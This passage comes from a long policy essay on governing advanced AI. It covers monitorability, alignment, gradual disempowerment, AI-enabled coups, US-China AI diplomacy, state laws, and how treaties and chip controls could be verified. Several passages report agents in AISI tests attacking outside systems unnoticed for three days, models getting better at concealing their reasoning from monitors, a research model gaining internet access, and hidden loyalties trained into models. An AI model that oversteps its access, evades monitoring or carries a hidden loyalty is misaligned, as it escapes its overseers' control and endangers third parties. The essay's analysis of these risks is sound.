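AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, so Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly say that testing exposed the problem and ordinary caution contained it. But the activity had started three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring, and AISI concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the activity from succeeding. The incident also weakens their expectation that faults will appear in less important jobs first, because the test put outsiders at risk.

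Oversight is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something wrong. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The experiments on this measure ability, so they don't show that models hide their reasoning when nobody asks them to. But monitors that rely on models being unable to hide things are becoming less reliable. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened containment after the summer's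 incidents while their ability to detect loss of control fell behind.

On 30 November the British government published a letter from AISI advising the prime minister. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which is the race between two rates that the frame describes. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

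None of this demonstrates that an AI system could take over the world. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers observed it for longer and ruled out a collision. The 2026 findings are further observations of this kind, and so far they have mostly been bad news. AI systems are also harder to study than asteroids, because they may behave differently when they are being observed.

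### Does loss of control bring back a threshold?

Several people now want to draw a line at recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called it a "tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already asked for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), a response to a joint statement on frontier AI by several heads of state.

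The usual argument against thresholds is that dangerous abilities soon become cheap to develop. This argument is weaker for misaligned AI because the first system able to escape control will probably be one of the most advanced in the world, and therefore what Toner calls a frontier target.

That advantage fades with time. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the ability to escape control spread at a similar speed, a limit on the biggest developers would soon have to cover many smaller ones, and Toner's story about inspectors searching for uranium in ordinary soil would apply after all. A threshold can delay the danger while researchers work on alignment, but if they never succeed, governments would have to keep tightening it.

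It is harder to say whether misalignment would matter under any institutions. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough ability, resources, access and permission to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People grant most of these other than ability, so the same model could be dangerous in a country that connects it to the power grid and fairly harmless in one that doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan base their whole approach on this. They accept that capabilities will keep growing and try to stop them from turning into power.

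Companies and armies will have strong reasons to give AI systems more access, however, and Stix and colleagues expect society to reach the state of vulnerability eventually unless it manages those pressures. A sufficiently capable system could also gain access by hacking or manipulating people, so at some level of ability, careful rules about access would stop working. That would make superintelligence a case of Bostrom's vulnerable world in which even strong institutions fail. Nobody knows where that level is, and good institutions can probably raise it.

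If there is such a level, even adequate institutions will help only if they are in place before AI reaches it. Self-improving AI could shorten the time available just when governments need more of it.

### Four combinations of cooperation and alignment

Cooperation and alignment can each succeed or fail without the other.

| | Researchers solve alignment | Alignment remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
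| **Rivals cooperate** | The remaining dangers are mostly misuse and malfunction, and the lessons from weapons largely apply | Agreements can hold back the most dangerous systems while research continues |
| **Rivals don't cooperate** | Each side has obedient AI to use against the other, so the security dilemma remains | Institutions can warn, contain smaller failures and help people recover, but may not survive the worst |

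Institutions would still have work to do even if alignment succeeded. Alignment, as usually defined, makes an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and some of them intend harm. Stix and colleagues also point out that a system with exactly the right aims can still malfunction, as an aircraft can, so somebody has to watch for faults and be able to intervene.

Without cooperation, a solution to alignment could make conflict more dangerous. A dictator who can rely completely on AI soldiers and police no longer has to worry that people will refuse orders. Rivals might also choose not to use the solution to save money, as they might with Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A published method protects everyone only if everyone who builds powerful AI adopts it, and getting them to do so requires the same agreements, inspections and penalties as any other safety rule.

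If rivals cooperate while alignment remains unsolved, their cooperation gives researchers time to solve it, but the record of arms control suggests that this time would be hard to secure. Governments would also have to decide who judges whether researchers have solved the problem, and a company that has spent billions while waiting to build its next system would be a poor choice.

Governments can't be sure whether the main danger comes from misaligned AI or from people, and the right policies differ. If alignment is unsolved, it is safer to keep the most powerful systems in a few closely watched places. If the main danger is people using AI against one another, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread AI widely, so that defenders have it and no company or state holds too much power. They doubt that a compromise would work. Some measures are useful either way, such as requiring developers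 to report incidents and building hospitals and power grids that people can run by hand.

Those measures matter most when both cooperation and alignment have failed. They could let a country recover from a limited loss of control, but they would do little against a system able to defeat every attempt to stop it. A serious failure that people survived might also make governments less willing to race. In the game, a sceptical government that raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 10% no longer wants to race against a rival that holds back. It would still need some reason to believe that its rival had reached the same conclusion.

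## Will AI strengthen or weaken the institutions that have to manage it?

The race between two rates leaves out AI's effect on the institutions themselves. Governments, firms and international bodies use AI too, and it could help them reach agreements they would otherwise miss. It could also weaken their reasons to look after the people they govern.

### Three ways a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides could have kept by agreeing beforehand to a division close to the war's likely outcome. In 1995 Fearon asked why governments fight anyway. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses Fearon's answer to work out where future technology might help prevent war.

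Suppose two countries both claim territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any split that gives the first between 50 and 70.

Private information can prevent this deal. If the first country has secret weapons, the second may think the first has only a 30% chance of winning. The second then expects 60 from war and will give up at most 40, which the first won't accept. The first country could reveal its weapons but, as with arms inspections, that could make them easier to destroy. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way of proving a claim without revealing anything else, might one day solve this problem. But cryptography can only prove claims about data, so somebody would still have to check that the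 data describe real weapons.

Even with the same information, the two countries may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose they agree to give the first country 60, and the new territory soon raises that country's chance of winning a later war to 90%. The first country would then accept no less than 80, leaving the second with 20 at most. The second country would do better to fight now, when it can expect 30.

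One remedy, which Assadi borrows from proposals for environmental treaties, is for each government to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks its promise. In this example, a deposit worth more than 40 would be enough, because the first country has only 40 left to take. But someone has to hold the money and decide when a government has cheated. Rivals might instead build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement automatically.

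A 2015 programming contest showed how a shared verification machine could be rigged. Entrants wrote software to confirm, under an imaginary disarmament treaty, whether an object was a real nuclear warhead, and they had to hide a flaw that expert readers would miss. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

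Governments can also be wrong about the facts. Assadi thinks the First World War might not have happened if leaders in Germany, Russia and Austria had understood that they were starting a total war. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide for people choosing careers, argues that AI forecasting and fact-checking tools could prevent some mistakes like this. It notes that companies have good commercial reasons to build forecasting tools for financial trading, but much less reason to do so for other purposes.

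A forecast settles an argument only if both governments believe it, and each may suspect the other of leaving out secret evidence. Better forecasting could also make some wars more likely. A country that is slowly weakening relative to a rival may stay at peace because it hasn't noticed, and an accurate forecast would give it a reason to fight while it still can.

### When AI wrote the compromise

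Negotiators also need someone to find a deal that both sides can accept. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators carried a single text between the Egyptian and Israeli leaders and went through 23 drafts in 13 days. AI can produce 23 drafts in a minute or two, but the drafts are useful only if people with opposing views accept one of them.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named their AI system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who discussed an issue rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree.

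People in groups of about five privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked those statements themselves, criticised the favourite, and then ranked revised versions.

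In 75 of the groups, the machine competed with a human mediator, a participant chosen at random who received some training and could earn a bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

Members also disagreed less afterwards. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group that split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40, so the average rise was equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. The score didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

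The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

These effects are modest, and AI may not have caused all of them. Opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that the procedure caused much of the convergence. The machine couldn't check facts, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing.

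Later work has tested AI mediators in disputes where people have something at stake. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller arguing about a basketball jersey with a customer played by an AI model. The sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal. AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than untrained human mediators did. They also suggested more trades, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review, but the evidence that this led to better deals was weak. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued each issue. Governments would rarely tell a mediator that much, so the experiment partly avoided the problem of private information.

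Some critics doubt that people should trust an AI mediator so readily. In a reply to the Habermas Machine experiments, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science*, 2025). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such choice. An earlier version of the system could give every member equal weight or consider only the member who disagreed most. These rules can favour different statements, so whoever sets the rule has some power over the result.

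*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another objection, from the critic Volpe, that a machine built to maximise consensus may undermine the free discussion it is supposed to support. The machine's designers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement as well as settle one.

A peace agreement also takes more than an acceptable text. Egypt and Israel have kept theirs since 1979 with the help of American aid and international observers in the Sinai, which good drafting could not have replaced.

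### When institutions stop needing people

AI mediation still takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them, which would make it possible to consult millions of people but would also remove them from the discussion.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many sensible substitutions like this one, without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in capabilities.

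Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. This dependence has pushed even autocratic governments to provide schools and tolerate some freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

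Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their people. They need little income tax, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Many more governments could end up in this position if AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from companies' AI profits. AI police would also make it harder to protest.

Competition would drive this process even if nobody wanted the result. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may likewise fear falling behind its rivals. Assadi gives the example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Almost nobody would have chosen that outcome, but farming spread because it fed more people from the same land, which let farmers win the fights over territory.

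AI could weaken the restraints that governments place on companies and that voters place on governments. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. Voters would then have less income and less power to strike, at a time when they needed both to counter the companies' influence.

Institutions may not abandon people so easily. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that strong institutions can last even when governments depend somewhat less on their people. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegian workers, so neither case shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone. Jedlička points out that such scenarios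 also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. If progress is uneven, people may have time to notice what they are losing and vote to protect it.

The argument does expose a gap in the idea of institutional capacity. A government with AI officials and AI police might score highly on every part of the definition, agreeing on rules quickly, enforcing them perfectly and recovering well from disasters, while its citizens had no say in the rules. Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI system do what its designers want is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

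### Concentrated power and coups

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anybody planning it, but some people would gain a great deal along the way. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes, as a worst case rather than a forecast, how a few companies might come to control much of the economy.

Governments competing with foreign rivals would exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and help to finance them. With cheaper capital and lighter regulation, these companies could buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. They could also raise prices once customers depended on them. If a firm replaced staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that cost $4 million, the supplier could later raise its price to $10 million or more before rehiring staff became cheaper. Governments would also depend more on AI companies, because income tax revenue would fall while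 more people needed benefits.

Competition would prevent much of this, since the firm in the example could switch to another AI supplier that still charged $4 million. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available AI would shrink the companies' power. AISI's finding that open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed ones within four to seven months suggests this is possible. But profits could still go to businesses that build products on top of the models, as they did with search engines and online shops. Cheap AI also wouldn't restore people's bargaining power as workers. Carvalho notes that European elites extended welfare and the vote partly because they feared riots and strikes, and the owners of automated factories would have less to fear from a strike.

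A small group could also take power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

The paper identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and every copy the army or the civil service used would have it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

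Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. The plot then has about a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree to require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and to give several bodies access to the most powerful systems. The last proposal partly conflicts with keeping dangerous models in a few closely guarded places. One way to reconcile the two is to have many overseers for a small number of data centres, so that no president or chief executive can give secret instructions alone.

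### Laws still take years

Institutions could also remain loyal to the public but act too slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely considered. Public consultation can take far longer. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how American doctors, patients and officials redesigned the system for allocating donated kidneys. The new system was widely praised, but creating it took 20 years.

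AI can speed up part of this work. Suppose a law takes 24 months, including six for drafting and analysis. If AI makes drafting and analysis ten times faster, the law takes 18.6 months. But if AI also doubles the pace of technical progress, the technology will change as much in those 18.6 months as it used to in 37, so the legislature will fall further behind despite working faster.

The remaining 18 months are harder to shorten because they are taken up by hearings, votes, court challenges and persuading people. Some of this delay is useful because it gives opponents time to find mistakes and makes it harder for a temporary majority to change the rules in its own favour. A government that used AI to pass laws in a week would be easier to capture.

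Good forecasts would help lawmakers decide when to act, even if AI couldn't make legislatures vote faster. Lawmakers who wait for proof may act too late, but Bengio and colleagues warn that rules made too early can lock in measures that don't work.

### Will the two effects cancel out?

AI is likely to strain institutions before it helps them, unless someone works to make the helpful tools available sooner. This is because the harm and the help depend on different people's decisions. A company can replace its staff with AI without asking anyone, but an AI mediator is useless until both sides of a dispute agree to use it.

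Even a tool that works may take years to reach the people who need it. 80,000 Hours compares the problem to the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, whose basic technology had existed since the mid-2000s. A foreign ministry would have to test a negotiation tool, protect its secrets from the company that runs the tool, and train diplomats who may not want to use it.

Powerful actors will probably get the best AI tools first. If only one side has AI that can predict what its rival will accept, that side can push for a better deal for itself instead of a fairer one. 80,000 Hours suggests making such tools widely available and helping important institutions to use them. It thinks the tools will do more good than harm because most bad decisions come from misunderstanding rather than malice. That seems right for a trade dispute or an accidental war, but better coordination would also help people planning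 a coup.

Better consultation would not make up for citizens' loss of bargaining power. Even if AI could accurately summarise the views of a million citizens every day, a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour could ignore those views. These tools would do the most good if people used them early to strengthen courts, elections and limits on military AI, while governments still had reasons to listen.

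How trustworthy the AI must be depends on the job. People can read a draft agreement and reject it, so a biased AI mediator can do only limited damage. They can compare an AI forecaster's past predictions with what happened, though a good record on small questions wouldn't rule out a false answer on a crucial one. An AI system that enforces a treaty is much riskier, because its makers may not discover a hidden loyalty until the system acts on it. Two rival governments could reasonably start by letting AI suggest wording, with each using its own model to check the text for tricks, while people decide whether anyone has broken the agreement.

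## Is cooperation on AI keeping pace with the technology?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed to start talks on AI safety, in September to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and in November, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. The technology advanced quickly over much the same period. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in March its agents completed 23% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, and by October an estimated 46%. Three agreements in about six months is fast for diplomacy, but none of them limits what either country may build.

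### From nuclear weapons to all military decisions

The United States and China first agreed on a rule about AI and weapons in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy commitment, since neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. The rule is also narrow, because a president who makes the decision can still be influenced by a computer's false report of an attack, like the one the Soviet warning system produced in 1983. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees new risks in bringing AI into nuclear powers' decision-making even if they never fully delegate control of the weapons.

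In September 2026, the United States and China added AI to the agenda of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

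The United States and China left most details of their channel for AI incidents open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed questions for the November round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a country that fails to report one. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would make reporting, now voluntary, closer to mandatory.

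It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel at a dialogue in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but news reports of their meeting and of Bessent's remarks afterwards mention no separate session of the dialogue. In an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the round only as planned for that month.

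Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second rule is narrower because it covers only major actions. For example, a warship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. The first rule would put a person in charge of that shot, but the second might leave it to the machine.

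*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The main evidence so far for the most ambitious of the agreements is a television interview with one American official.

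### A channel for bad news

Lonergan classifies the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. They could still be useful, as the Washington-Moscow hotline was even though it didn't limit weapons.

An incident channel would be most useful if AI agents attacked foreign computers without orders, as agents did during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have to judge quickly whether the American government was responsible. A prompt and believable call might prevent retaliation. But the Americans would first have to notice the attack, and the agents in the British tests had been active for three days before anyone noticed.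 The Chinese would also have to answer, and in February 2023 their defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials defend the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it, and a state has good reason to refuse openness that shows a rival where it is weak, as Coe and Vaynman found with inspections.

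Abiri argues that incident reports work only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Even that may be too late, because a rule that applies only at release would not cover models that companies keep internal. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold such models, which are far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A worldwide rule looks unlikely soon, since Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

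### Rivals while they talk

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A month earlier, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. An export control can keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it can also keep useful ones from a rival, so neither government can easily tell what the other intends. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the meeting left the disputes over chips and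 export controls unresolved.

Both governments also talk about AI as something to win. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins". She notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, whose stated aim is to take the "commanding heights" in science and technology. A government that means this literally will treat second place as a disaster. In the race game, fear of losing makes countries demand much more trust before they hold back.

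Bessent argued that the understanding on military decisions has nothing to do with this competition. He is partly right, because Washington and Moscow agreed on many things while competing, and keeping an officer involved is little disadvantage to an army in peacetime. It could be a serious disadvantage in a fast war, where the side that let its machines decide would act first. The understanding would then depend on both armies' honesty, because nobody has proposed a way to check compliance.

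### What three American states require

Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who said that cooperation might be slow at the federal level but that California could go first. California has already done so within the United States with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

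New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens that deadline to 72 hours. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Each law adds a requirement that the one before it lacked, and the audits should reduce reliance on companies' assessments of their own work.

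The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. A company that spent $1 billion a year on serving its models could save about $50 million by dropping weapons classifiers as costly as Anthropic's, so a $1 million fine would not deter it. The laws are better at exposing problems than at penalizing them. Their reporting rules make bad publicity and lawsuits from victims more likely, and those might deter the company.

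Federal law could go further. The newsletter Transformer argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the Democrats' midterm victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

### Can companies legally slow down together?

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

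OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that a leading company can stop its main work, fix something and start again. But the pause was too short for a competitor to gain much, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Nobody knows whether it would pause for a year while rivals carried on. Anthropic has said that it would not pause in that situation unless it had clear evidence of a lead.

A longer pause would probably need several companies to stop together, as some of their leaders suggested in September. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could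 hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

The subscribers' lawsuit follows ordinary antitrust reasoning. If competing firms agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products and may pay more for them, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several chief executives can express the same opinion in public without one.

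American law also lets competitors lobby together for regulation, so the safest course for companies that want to slow down together is to ask the government to order all of them to do it. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it easier to share test results and incident reports, but it would probably offer much less protection to companies that agreed among themselves to stop training.

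### When does secret cheating pay?

States that wanted to slow AI development together would not face antitrust law, but they would have to verify each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require owners to move any cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips to a declared, monitored site.

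The other form of joint restraint is a shared programme. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that only a single international institution be allowed to build the most advanced AI. This would simplify inspection, because any very large training run elsewhere would break the rules whatever its purpose. But the institution would hold enormous power, and its members would still need to make sure that none of them was also running a private project.

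Either version depends on making secret cheating a bad bet. In its simplest form, the condition is

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

If cheating brings a gain of 30 and the penalty is 100, inspectors need more than a 30% chance of detecting it to deter it. If the penalty is only 40, they need more than a 75% chance. A penalty smaller than the gain would not deter cheating even if inspectors always detected it.

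This version assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after inspectors catch it, which is likely if it has finished training and copied the model. If inspectors catch it early enough to stop the run, it loses the gain and still faces the penalty. Early detection therefore lowers the required chance of detection most where penalties are weak, from 75% to 43% in the second case, compared with 30% to 23% in the first.

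Penalties between great powers are usually weak. The obvious penalty for cheating on an agreement is to cut off the cheat's supply of chips, but the United States already withholds its best chips from China. Bessent said the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China has ordered few of them while it builds its own. A threat to withhold chips adds little if a country already can't get them or no longer wants them. Washington could instead offer China better chips in return for compliance and threaten to cut them off if it cheats, but that would reverse present US policy.

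### How many chips could a country hide?

Checks on declared data centres could be very effective. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If 5% of a country's declared chips were working on a secret run, a random sample of 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was, whether the country had ten thousand chips or ten million.

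A country cheating carefully would therefore use chips it had never declared. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and achieves perhaps 40% of that during training. To do 10^26 operations in 100 days, a country would need about 29,000 of these chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would have a reasonable chance of revealing such a site. A run of 10^25 operations would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and the site could pass for an ordinary factory. At 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty, 290 chips would be enough. This is why the treaty has to control clusters as small as 16 chips.

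Undeclared chips on this scale almost certainly exist. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could do nearly five secret runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. The wide range is a problem because inspectors can't tell that chips are missing unless they know how many there should be.

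Strong checks in one place do not make up for weak ones elsewhere, because a cheat can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs in declared data centres but only 20% of those at hidden sites, a cheat would use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught. That is too low even in the easier example above. Raising it would require counting chips as they leave the factories. This is feasible because few factories make the most advanced chips, but China would have to open its plants too. It would also require informants like the defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, since a secret training project would employ people who might talk.

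Chip checks could probably support a limit on the largest training runs, if both countries agreed to count new chips and accounted for the old ones. A limit as low as 10^24 operations would be much harder to enforce. Governments would also have to keep lowering either limit as training became more efficient.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They expect that a state close to dominating the world with AI would face sabotage from states that feared it. Rivals could bribe or plant insiders, hack the project, cut off power or cooling to its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A state that knows this should not expect to win a race for dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it safer,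 they want governments to explain beforehand what would provoke each kind of attack and to build data centres far from cities.

The proposal addresses the weak part of the cheating condition, because sabotage needs no court or treaty and removes the gain from cheating. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage.

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI system has to know when to strike, and it must strike before the system exists. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a government can wait until it is attacked before retaliating. A data centre training a customer-service model looks much like one training a system meant to dominate the world. If a government had a 5% chance each year of mistaking the first for the second, it would have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in a decade, and the country it attacked might have nuclear weapons.

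Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI project could recover even faster if it kept copies of its models elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to stop terrorists from stealing models, but the security this requires makes sabotage by rivals harder. States could protect the models and leave the cooling plants exposed, but few generals would agree to leave a vital site open to attack.

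### Staying ahead

Trying to keep a lead requires less trust than any of the other strategies. A coalition of democracies that is a year ahead can spend several months making its systems safe without being overtaken, and doesn't have to believe anything its rivals say. Bessent made a version of this argument in November, when he called a lead for American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. The lead in hardware looks large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's biggest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

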